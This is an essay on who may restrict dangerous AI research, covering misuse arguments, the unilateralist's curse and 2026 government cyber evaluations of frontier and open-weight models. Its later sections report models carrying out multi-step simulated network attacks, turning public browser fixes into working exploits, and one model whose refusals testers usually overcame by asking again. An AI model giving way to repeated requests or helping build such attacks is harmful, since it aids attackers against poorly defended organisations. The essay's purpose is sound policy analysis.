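# Secrecy and Openness in Dangerous AI Research: Who May Restrict Knowledge, and by What Right

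## What is being restricted, by whom and from whom?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers customarily publish their methods, and many share their code and data. Some of this work could help people do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks, so researchers, companies and governments sometimes keep parts of it from the public. Supporters cite the danger of misuse, the deliberate use of knowledge or a model to cause harm. Critics answer that a few experts have no right to decide what everyone else may know.

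Both positions appear in one document, the Montréal Declaration (2018), a list of ten ethical principles for AI. A team mostly from Quebec's universities wrote it after some fifteen workshops with, according to the Declaration's website, over 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders. Under the heading of democratic participation, the Declaration says that "Artificial intelligence research should remain open and accessible to all." Under the heading of prudence, it says that when misuse of a system is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety, "it is prudent to restrict open access and public dissemination to its algorithm".

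*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) presents the two sentences as conflicting, but its quotation stops just before the words "to its algorithm", which makes the conflict look wider than it is. The Declaration allows a restriction on the algorithm of a dangerous system. Under its democratic participation principle, everyone should likewise have access to the code that public authorities use to make decisions, unless misuse of that code carries a high risk of serious danger. Some conflict remains, because the glossary defines an algorithm as a method of solving a problem by a finite and unambiguous series of operations, and a great many AI papers simply describe such a method. The drafters also declined to rank their principles and left the weighing to circumstances. They did require that code always remain open to the relevant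 public authorities for checking, so a developer who follows the Declaration may hide a dangerous algorithm from the public but not from the state. They did not settle who decides whether misuse is probable enough to justify a restriction.

People who accept both sentences can still disagree about a given paper, and Whittlestone and Ovadya trace most of the disagreement to beliefs about facts. Some fear misuse most, while others fear that less openness will hand control of AI to a few wealthy groups and nations. Some expect a rival to publish the same result anyway, while others think that even a delay gives defenders time to prepare, as it does in computer security. They also disagree about whether much more dangerous systems will arrive soon, in which case rules for handling them are worth developing early.

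### What a developer can withhold

To build a modern AI model, a developer starts with ideas about how to make a program learn, writes code to implement them, gathers training data such as text or images, and runs the code on the data using many processors. This run produces the model weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, including the behaviour that the developer added for safety.

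Each of these can be kept private while the others are released, and each gives an outsider something different. A paper conveys the idea, but Krakovna (2016) pointed out in *Clopen AI* that a reader may struggle to reproduce a neural network's performance from it, because so much depends on hand-tuned settings. She therefore thought papers and data less dangerous to share than code. Weights save the outsider nearly all the work, because the expensive training is already done. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, and its developer cannot undo the release because it cannot recall the copies.

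A company can also keep a model's weights on its own machines and sell only access to the model over the internet, which lets it refuse certain requests or cut off certain customers. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-5.5 this way in April 2026 and let only vetted users make the riskier cybersecurity requests, while its competitor Anthropic kept Mythos, a model of similar ability, from general release.

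Secrecy can also cover facts about the project, including its makers' aims, what the model can do, how it did in safety tests, and whether the project exists. Nobody can build anything with these facts, but the public needs them to judge what a company is doing.

Whittlestone and Ovadya add that developers choose not only what to release but also when and to whom. Restricted access, which means letting only chosen people use or see something, is one of many options. Complete openness was never the norm either. They note that in 2019 few researchers regularly published systems that a reader could simply run.

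Openness in one respect is a poor guide to openness in another. A company may let anyone download its models but disclose little about how it made them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, computing, models and users. Among companies whose flagship models are open, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30, which is below the mean for all thirteen.

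### Technical and strategic information

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described openness as having several dimensions, each of which can vary by degree. He observed that even the most open laboratory of the day could have gone further by putting webcams and microphones in its meeting rooms. He considered each kind of openness separately and asked whether more of it would be good for the world.

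| Kind of openness | Bostrom's assessment | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good, provided little else leaks out with them | Outsiders can correct a developer's optimism about its own system |
| Values, goals and governance | Generally welcome | Builds trust and favours projects whose goals many people share |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare and supervise, but rivals may speed up |
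| Science and source code | Good in the near term, doubtful in the long term | Spreads the benefits, but leaves a leading developer less room to slow down |
| Training data | Much as for source code | People's privacy is sometimes at stake too |

Krakovna, drawing on Bostrom's paper, distinguished technical information from strategic information. Technical information, such as papers, data and source code, helps someone build a system. Strategic information includes goals, forecasts, timelines and details such as who sits on an ethics board. Bostrom judged openness about safety methods and goals to be good whether one cares chiefly about people now alive or gives equal weight to future generations. The two outlooks differ on sharing science and source code. Sharing them brings benefits sooner, which matters a great deal to people now alive, but it also makes the race between developers closer,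 and Bostrom expected a close race to reduce safety work.

He considered a compromise in which a project starts open and closes once its work becomes dangerous. But one of the best reasons for openness is that it assures people no small group will monopolise AI, and a developer that can close whenever it likes gives no such assurance.

All of this is argument rather than measurement, and Bostrom called his conclusions tentative. They also depend on his stated condition that a developer can be open about one thing without revealing much about another. That condition often fails. In October 2026 Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described negotiations between AI companies and the outside evaluators who test their models. According to a person with knowledge of past dealings, information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can be the same information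 an evaluator needs to judge the model's risk. A convincing account of a model's safety record, which is strategic information, may have to include some technical details of how the model works.

Even safety methods, the easiest case in Bostrom's table, can have commercial value. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* lists reasons a company might keep them private: customers will pay for the one laboratory known for safety, safer models are often more useful, and the first firm able to comply with a new regulation gains an advantage over its competitors.

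### Silence, refusal and prohibition

"Secrecy" can mean staying silent about one's own work, refusing others access to something one holds, or forbidding others to do research or to publish. These acts need quite different justifications.

Researchers ordinarily need no permission to stay silent, since nobody has to report every experiment. Their silence needs more justification when they are withholding a danger to other people. The drafters in Montréal wanted businesses in hazardous sectors to share, publicly and worldwide, the errors and flaws they discover. Current practice falls short of this. *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a University of Cambridge summary of research on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), says most developers share little about safety, evaluations or effects on society.

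Whoever owns or controls a thing can refuse others access to it for reasons unrelated to public danger. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models. According to *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*, published by the Greek outlet Liberal.gr, Anthropic told TechCrunch that OpenAI's staff had used Claude's programming tools ahead of the release of GPT-5, and that its terms bar customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI kept its access for safety work and evaluation.

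Prohibition reaches furthest because it stops people from using or sharing what they themselves know. A legislature can ban a scientist's research without the scientist's consent, but a company can prohibit only by agreement. Such agreements can be strict, though their terms vary. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator may not publish confidential information without the company's consent. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes an October 2026 arrangement in which Anthropic cannot veto the findings of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access need its approval to publish.

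Individual researchers, companies and governments can all restrict AI research, and who decides matters as much as what they decide. A single researcher can withhold a result, or can publish it and override every colleague who would have kept it secret. Many researchers have lost that choice to their employers. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* (2024) reports that after OpenAI's ChatGPT set off a commercial race, leading AI firms asked employees to keep their advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers altogether. Companies make these decisions under their own rules. Google's policy in 2019, quoted by Whittlestone and Ovadya, was to share research generally but to review it first for potential for abuse. The state can overrule both researchers and companies. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (June 2026) relayed reports that the White House had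 told OpenAI not to release its new model publicly yet and would approve customers one by one.

A researcher's silence binds only that researcher, a company's rules bind its staff, customers and contractors, and a state's orders can bind everyone in its territory. Restrictions also differ in whom they keep from knowing. A company's secret raises no major political question when it is kept from rivals, but is harder to defend when it is kept from the public or from the officials who are supposed to supervise the company.

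### Commercial reasons for secrecy

Firms would have reasons to keep AI research secret even if AI were harmless. Ideas are expensive to develop but cheap to copy, and Bostrom gives the standard economic argument that a firm earns less from its ideas, and has less reason to pay for research, if it can't stop others from using them. Openness can also be profitable. Talented researchers like to publish because papers build their reputations, so a company that lets them publish recruits more easily. A firm may also give software away to sell related consulting. Since companies can have commercial reasons for either choice, we can't infer public spirit from their openness or guilt from their secrecy.

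AI research appears to have become more secretive since Bostrom wrote. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish; Slashdot excerpted the report under the title *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*. Three former researchers told the newspaper that the laboratory was most reluctant to share papers that competitors could exploit or that made Google's Gemini models look bad. In July 2026 *Science* ran the headline "AI's top startups are barely publishing their research", as the blog Roughly Daily noted.

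The figures are consistent with this but need careful interpretation. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that the share of empirical papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021. The share could have fallen because universities submitted more papers or because companies submitted fewer. Wan and colleagues found that the average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but they had also revised the indicators and added companies, which may explain some of the drop. These changes don't explain all of it, since AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

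Outsiders can rarely tell whether a given secret is about safety or money. A company that withholds its model's weights keeps them from both criminals and competitors. When OpenAI announced in 2019 that it would not immediately release the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing malicious uses, the researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that the move was either futile or a way of creating hype. Neither side could prove the other wrong from the decision alone. What a company withholds gives a partial clue. Wan and colleagues found companies especially secretive about training data and computing power, and a list of data sources is probably more useful to a rival, or to a lawyer with a copyright claim, than to someone planning an attack. A company's account of its own motives adds little even when it is sincere, since most groups, as Bostrom remarks, will think themselves exceptionally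 altruistic whether or not they are.

### Legitimacy

Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established procedures for publication decisions, partly to stop laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping their advances to themselves, and partly to give the decisions legitimacy. They did not define legitimacy. Here it means the moral standing of a person or body to make a decision that binds or endangers others.

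Knowing that something is dangerous does not by itself entitle a person to restrict it. Suppose a structural engineer notices that her neighbour's balcony is about to give way. She may warn the neighbour, but she may not let herself in and nail the balcony door shut, even though she knows more about balconies than the neighbour does. The town's building inspector also knows less than she does, but he may close the balcony because the town has given him that job under rules that let the neighbour appeal.

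The definition includes decisions that endanger others because releasing something can require standing too. If the neighbour knocks out a wall that holds up the flats above, owning the wall is a poor justification for endangering the people upstairs. A developer that puts a dangerous model's weights online makes a choice on behalf of everyone the model might be used against. Withholding a useful model is also a choice on behalf of everyone it might have helped, though the law may well allow both decisions.

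Whether a restriction on AI research reduces harm is a separate question from who may impose it. Experts might be the best judges of whether a restriction would reduce harm and still have no right to impose it, while a parliament might have the right to impose one that achieves nothing.

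## How could open AI research help people do harm?

Suppose that a research group finds a way to make an ordinary AI model much better at breaking into computer networks, and must decide whether to publish it. The case for keeping it private has four premises:

1. The result lowers the skill or cost that some harm requires.
2. Some of the people who receive it would use it to do that harm.
3. The harm outweighs the benefit that the world loses if the group stays silent.
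4. Nobody can undo publication.

Research groups rarely know whether publishing a method would do more harm than good. When they are unsure, they should want stronger evidence for publishing than for waiting, because they can publish later but cannot take a paper back. This argument holds only if silence would keep the method from people who would misuse it, which is often doubtful.

The expected extra harm from publishing is roughly n × Δp × H, where n is the number of would-be attackers who learn of the result, Δp is the increase in each one's chance of success, and H is the damage from one successful attack. As an invented example, suppose a million people read the paper and one in 100,000 of them wants to attack somebody, so n is 10. If the method raises each attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3%, publishing adds an expected 0.2 successful attacks. The benefits of a good paper might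 easily outweigh that if an attack empties a few bank accounts, but probably not if it cuts off a city's power in winter.

Only the marginal risk of a release counts, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. This risk is zero if attackers would do equally well with the tools they already have.

### Skill and cost

Many attacks are rare because they take skilled work. A fraudster who studies each victim and writes a personal email will fool a larger share of them than one who sends everybody the same message, but has time to target far fewer people. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, expected AI to weaken this trade-off by automating the work, so that more people could carry out such attacks, more often and against more victims. They also expected AI to make possible some attacks that people could hardly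 manage by hand, such as directing a swarm of thousands of small drones.

Research can help an attacker even if it contains no instructions. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information, and describes several types. A blueprint for a bomb is a data hazard, because the details themselves are dangerous. An idea hazard can arise without details, because a competent engineer may need only the general idea, or just the news that somebody has made it work. Even already published material can create an attention hazard, because an attacker with many possible methods to choose from benefits from learning which ones experts fear most. In AI, model weights are the closest thing to a blueprint, a paper on a training method spreads an idea, and a report that a freely available model is unusually good at hacking draws attention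 to it.

Attention hazards weaken the common argument that publicizing a result does no harm if it is already public, because drawing attention to it can still lead people to misuse it. They also make secrecy difficult, because a visible attempt to hide something draws attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

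Still, open research often doesn't reduce the skill or cost needed to do harm. Attackers may already have an equally cheap way to do it, or they may lack something other than knowledge, such as materials, money or practical experience.

### Willing attackers

Anyone can read a paper posted on the internet, so some readers may mean harm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, forecasts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it spreads into everyday software, above all for propaganda and recruitment, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published at Harvard in October 2026, reports that AI developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern. Both papers describe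 expert expectations about attacks that have not yet happened.

Publishing a result adds to the danger only if some people who want to do harm can use it and could not have obtained it otherwise. A state intelligence service may have already made the discovery itself, and Brundage and colleagues pointed out that it can also steal research. A lone extremist may prefer a method he already knows. Publication most helps attackers whose abilities fall between these two, and their number is hard to estimate. It could be small for a paper that takes a doctorate to follow, but much larger for a model that does the work for them.

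### The lost benefit

Bostrom catalogued the dangers of knowledge at length, but he wrote that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though no hazard existed. He argued that the world may already invest too little in finding and spreading information, and that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge.

Open AI research can help defenders as well as attackers. A method for finding software flaws, for example, can help a company repair them or a thief exploit them. The offence-defence balance refers to which side a piece of knowledge helps more. Brundage and colleagues did not claim to have settled that question, but they expected governments and large companies to install new protections first, while small firms, poorer states and individuals would depend on others to build protections into cheap, widely used products.

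Much of the disagreement is about how to treat unlikely catastrophes. Bostrom held that a threat to humanity's survival can deserve substantial concern even if it is very unlikely and remote, because so much is at stake. On this view, a small chance of enormous harm can outweigh large and certain benefits. But nobody can estimate such small probabilities well, and anyone who reasons this way can justify withholding almost anything by imagining a bad enough outcome.

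The people who make the estimates may be biased as well. Bostrom quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought many insiders owe most of their power to their access to secrets and so naturally regard publication as dangerous. Bostrom also suspected scholars of the opposite bias, since they tend to think their own field deserves support. One response he sketched was to bring less prejudiced outsiders into the discussion and give democratic processes more influence over what scientists study.

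### Permanence

Barnett (2026) considered in *The Closing Window* which developments could leave governments unable to restrain AI later. He included the release of catastrophically dangerous models, along with the spread of hardware and continued progress in algorithms. Since people may not recognise the point of no return when they reach it, he recommended taking precautions while they are still fairly easy.

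A publication can become harmless even though nobody can recall it. Instructions for exploiting a flaw in a program don't work against anyone who has installed the fix. Withholding research can also have permanent effects. If criminals shut down a hospital's computers in an attack that an unpublished method would have helped prevent, publishing the method a year later won't undo the harm to patients.

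### The proposals of 2018

Researchers were discussing these problems long before AI models could carry out a network attack by themselves. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors came mostly from universities, research institutes and companies. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, worked at OpenAI at the time and later helped found Anthropic. The paper's four general recommendations were that policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they study, the field should borrow practices from areas with more experience of the problem, and a wider range of people should join the discussion.

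Brundage and colleagues raised questions about openness for further study instead of proposing a scheme. They asked whether researchers in sensitive areas should assess the risks of a result before publishing it, or whether 2018 was too early for this. They also asked whether trusted organisations could share some results only with one another, and whether a company could let customers use a model widely without giving them its technical details, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 in 2026. They had a precedent in computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in an important system delay publishing it until the developers have had a chance to fix it.

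They did not expect limits on the spread of code to succeed fully, because some people would ignore them and well-funded attackers would use spies. They were more hopeful that better security, careful disclosure and warnings to policymakers could together stop less capable attackers.

They also warned that worries about misuse "should not be used as an excuse to" cut openness further than necessary, for instance when a company's actual concern is its competitors. They said that anyone who introduced a restriction should give the reasons publicly so that others could evaluate them. This is hard for a company to do, since fully explaining why a result is dangerous may draw attention to it.

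### The unilateralist's curse

When a group is deciding whether to publish a dangerous result, other groups usually have the same result or soon will, and any one of them can publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this makes dangerous actions too likely, even when everyone involved is careful and well-meaning.

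Suppose that 20 groups hold a result that would be better kept secret. Each studies the question independently and has a 5% chance of wrongly judging that publication is safe, so each has a 95% chance of staying silent. The chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

With five groups, the chance that at least one publishes would be about 23%, and with fifty about 92%. One publication is enough to enable the harm, even if nineteen other groups correctly decide not to publish.

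The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's value. As more people estimate a value, their average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to get further above it. When anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person's estimate determines whether someone acts.

Bostrom and colleagues give a more general version. Let V be the true value of an action, negative if the action is harmful, and suppose each of N agents estimates V as its true value plus a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, an agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and at least one agent does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the action is harmful by one standard deviation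 of the error, p is about 16%. With four such agents, the chance that at least one acts is about one half.

The calculation assumes that the groups err independently. If all 20 groups relied on the same faulty safety test, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that anyone published would fall from 64% towards 5%.

The introduction of wild rabbits to Australia is an example from outside AI. Many people there could have introduced them, but Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, was the one who did, importing a dozen or two in 1859. He expected a few rabbits to do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

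Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, under which people who can act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias toward acting. An agent can apply it without talking to anybody, by supposing that it is the most optimistic agent and asking whether the action still looks worthwhile. In one version of their model, an agent who shares the decision with one other should act only if its estimate of the action's value is above 0.54 standard deviations of the error. With three others, the threshold rises to 1. Agents can also follow a law, take a vote, or pool what they know, although pooling knowledge of a dangerous result may itself spread the danger.

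Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the vote should go to the people able to act, everyone competent to judge, or everyone the action would affect. In one of their cases, two of the three agents who could act are in favour, while almost all of the millions who would bear the consequences are against. They also remark that letting the tallest agent decide would remove the bias. So a researcher who accepts their argument has a reason not to decide alone whether to publish, but still does not know who should decide instead.

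The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one person can block an action, so a committee that gives every member a veto will allow too little publication rather than too much. If publication required the agreement of 20 reviewers, and each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless paper, 64% of harmless papers would never appear.

Two forum posts dispute how much the curse matters. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the main result depends on agents ignoring the presence of others, which a rational agent would take into account, as successful bidders do in auctions. Bostrom and colleagues had already said this, but doubted that people can reason this way in practice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that much of the progress in history has come from people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues concede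 that their principle would probably have told Daniel Ellsberg not to leak the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, because most of those with access to them presumably opposed a leak. But they add that we may remember the successes of such defiance better than the failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have been a useful corrective.

That reply fits some AI developers better than others. They thought scientists had little bias against acting alone, because prizes go to whoever is first. But several leading AI companies have since told their staff to publish less, for commercial reasons. Where an employer already holds back most results, more pressure to withhold them could easily be too much. The curse is a greater worry among university groups and open-weight developers, who can release a result without anyone else's agreement.

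### Less time for safety

Openness could make AI more dangerous even if nobody meant harm. Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness makes this argument about powerful systems that their makers fail to control. When developers publish their code and ideas, they all work with the same methods and differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the leader.

Suppose the leader needs six months after finishing a system to build and test its controls, because part of that work can't begin until the system exists. A leader two years ahead can wait that long and stay in front, but one that is three months ahead would have to let a less careful rival overtake it. Controls that reduce performance create the same problem, and Bostrom imagined a safe system that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will go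 ahead without adequate controls, and makes it harder for them to agree to slow down.

Bostrom also gave reasons in favor of openness. Developers who expect a share of the benefits whoever wins have less reason to hurry, and a firm commitment to openness could give them that expectation. If the dangerous stage is still far off, anything researchers publish now would have spread by then anyway, so openness today does little harm. The argument against openness also has a weakness, because a long lead makes a pause possible but does not guarantee one. A company with a two-year lead may simply use the time to earn more money.

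### What current models add

The most direct way to test whether AI lowers the skill needed to cause harm is to randomly give some people AI help and others none, then compare what they can do. Hong and colleagues published such a trial in February 2026, with 153 participants doing practical laboratory biology. They found no significant effect of AI help.

A trial of this size can miss a fairly large effect. Suppose the participants were split evenly into two groups and half of those without AI succeeded at a task. About 72% of those with AI would then have to succeed for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The participants also used models from mid-2025, and newer models might help more.

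Models already do better on written questions than in the laboratory. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared frontier models, those among the most capable at the time, with experts who held doctorates or had equivalent experience. The experts scored 38% on its biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. According to AISI, frontier models have far surpassed the experts in biology and are catching up fast in chemistry. It adds that knowledge alone falls well short of the laboratory support a researcher with a doctorate can give, although models have also improved considerably at writing procedures and troubleshooting experiments. These results are consistent with those of Hong and colleagues if beginners struggle mainly with the manual work.

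The evidence is stronger in cybersecurity, where the harmful work takes place on a computer and a tester can let the model attempt all of it. In April 2026 AISI tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release. One set of tests used "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a system to find hidden text. The other used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model attacks in many steps. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of expert-level exercises and was the first to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones at a time when models' cyber capabilities were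 already improving rapidly.

By May the figures were higher. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Mythos Preview completed the company-network attack in six of ten attempts. In three of ten, it also completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, which no model had managed before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company-network attack in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few for a fine comparison, and the rise from three to six could be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain why two companies' models can now complete such an attack at all.

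The simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, and AISI says its evidence does not show how the models would perform against a company that defends itself. The tests therefore support the claim that AI lowers the skill needed to attack a badly protected network, such as those of many small organisations. They provide little evidence about attacks on a well-protected network, such as a bank's.

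The concern is growing because models' cyber capabilities are improving quickly. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Task length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the eight-month rate and nearly sixfold at the 4.7-month rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI does not yet know whether a faster trend has begun.

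AISI has no model to sell, whereas developers have an interest in what people believe about theirs. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber ability, one step above High. OpenAI both defined that level and judged that the model had reached it. A company that calls its own model dangerous may lose sales by having to restrict it, but it is also advertising the model's power. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* sets out the case of sceptics, who point out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch. However, OpenAI let only vetted users make riskier cyber requests of GPT-5.5, so the lack of a catastrophe is weak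 evidence about what would happen if everyone had unrestricted access to the same abilities.

Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can try to remove, are approaching that point. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when AISI tested it. AISI found that it did about as well on narrow tasks as a closed Anthropic model from February, and about as well on the longer cyber ranges as one from the previous November. That put it four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The smaller gap also bears on Bostrom's fear of a race, because a company that stopped for six months to work on safety, as in his example, would lose most or all of its lead in cyber ability over open-weight developers.

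## Does withholding research reduce the harm?

Withholding a dangerous result keeps it from both attackers and defenders, so secrecy can either reduce harm or increase it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that determine which effect is larger. It considers only deliberate misuse and its prevention, not the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public oversight of laboratories. A researcher could therefore conclude that publishing would help attackers more than defenders and still have good reason to publish.

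### What publication gives each side

The attackers who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Even these attackers gain little if they never read scientific papers, or if they would hear of the result from other attackers anyway.

Which attackers a release helps depends on what the researchers release. The insight in a paper chiefly helps highly skilled people who had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could write it from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train a model. Publishing a paper but withholding the weights therefore hinders attackers without money, but it may give a well-funded attacker the insight he was missing.

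Defenders, too, gain from knowledge only if they would not otherwise have had it and can use it. Even then, somebody has to look for a remedy, a remedy has to exist, and it has to reach the people at risk at a price they will pay. A warning is most useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses, and of little use when a technology has one obvious misuse that everybody already knows about.

In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He wrote that there was no simple and complete remedy except to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in hotels and offices all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although publishing flaws was normal in computer security. Some knowledge helps defenders even less, such as the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium, which is no use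 to someone building a shelter against a nuclear bomb.

### Software flaws and AI research

Shevlane and Dafoe think the computer security custom of publishing a software flaw after the developer has had time to fix it often reduces harm. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and many programs install fixes automatically. Keeping the flaw secret would also achieve little, because flaws are plentiful and attackers can find them more easily than they can make scientific discoveries.

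By 2019 AI researchers were using the same arguments to defend publishing models that others could misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the arguments fitted AI less well, because misuse of AI often exploits the ways people deal with one another. In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive over the telephone. They relied on people recognising each other by voice, which no software update can change. Telling the public to distrust what they read may also lead them to stop believing things that are true.

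Software that detects AI-generated speech or text might help, and researchers can sometimes build a detector from the same model an attacker would use. But attackers can train their systems to evade it. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study the threat. When the team removed the articles its detector caught, the detector did worse on the rest unless it could train on many new examples. A detector for faked voices might also have to monitor everyone's calls, and would sometimes flag ordinary conversations.

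Some defenders do not need the publication either. Facebook, for example, employs many AI researchers who could probably discover a method themselves, whereas many fraudsters could not. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research that could be misused would do more to help misuse than to prevent it. They reasoned from general features of the field and did not count cases.

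Models have since become good at hacking, which exploits software weaknesses that programmers can fix. This makes the comparison with computer security closer, but publishing a model that is good at finding flaws still differs greatly from publishing a single flaw, which needs one fix. The model can expose a great many flaws at once, and the maker of each program then has to find and fix its own.

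Defenders who get such a model early can use it to fix many more bugs. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after gaining access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. But Mozilla has its own security engineers and can send updates to its users over the internet, while many organisations that run old software have neither advantage.

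Withholding the details of a software flaw also protects users less now that AI can build an attack from the fix, which shows where the flaw was. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. But an attacker may not need the report. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment from October 2026 in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 worked from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could do the same with fixes for Windows, whose source code is not public. This step used to require scarce expertise, which slowed attackers down and gave users time to update.

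### Marginal risk

To estimate the marginal risk of releasing a model, we need a baseline, such as what an attacker could already do with a search engine or a model that a company sells access to.

In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues reviewed the evidence on the risks of open models. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan wrote in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* that the team had found very little evidence that open language models could help bad actors more than closed models, or even more than tools without AI. A paper from MIT had claimed that AI could increase biological risks, but the information obtained from open models for the paper was widely available online, including on Wikipedia. In a simulation by the research organisation RAND, people with access to open models did no better at planning biological weapons than people who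 had only the internet. In cybersecurity, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the evidence suggested that AI helped defenders more than attackers.

Narayanan and Kapoor made an exception for image generators. People had widely used versions of the open model Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent. When people used a closed Microsoft model to make nude images of Taylor Swift, the company quickly fixed the model, but nobody can fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Even here, Narayanan and Kapoor favored action against the websites that distribute such images over limits on releasing models.

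Their conclusion about language models was reasonable for early 2024. The open models they discussed, such as Meta's Llama 2, were weaker than GPT-4, which reportedly cost more than twenty times as much to train. The conclusion has held up fairly well for biology. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues also found no significant effect, though it used models from mid-2025.

It is now out of date for cybersecurity. Open-weight models can carry out long parts of an attack on a simulated network, and their safeguards do little to prevent this. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, AISI could usually get it to comply by asking again a few times. The Decoder reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 helped British and American government testers develop attacks without refusing, although it remained well behind the best American models. The baseline has also changed, because OpenAI and Anthropic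 now restrict the riskiest cyber abilities to chosen users. An attacker who downloads an equally able open model therefore gains something he can't buy.

These tests measure what models can do, but it is harder to tell how much harm has followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position after "Black October", a run of disclosures of critical software flaws. But disclosing a flaw also lets people fix it, and he took reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system was working.

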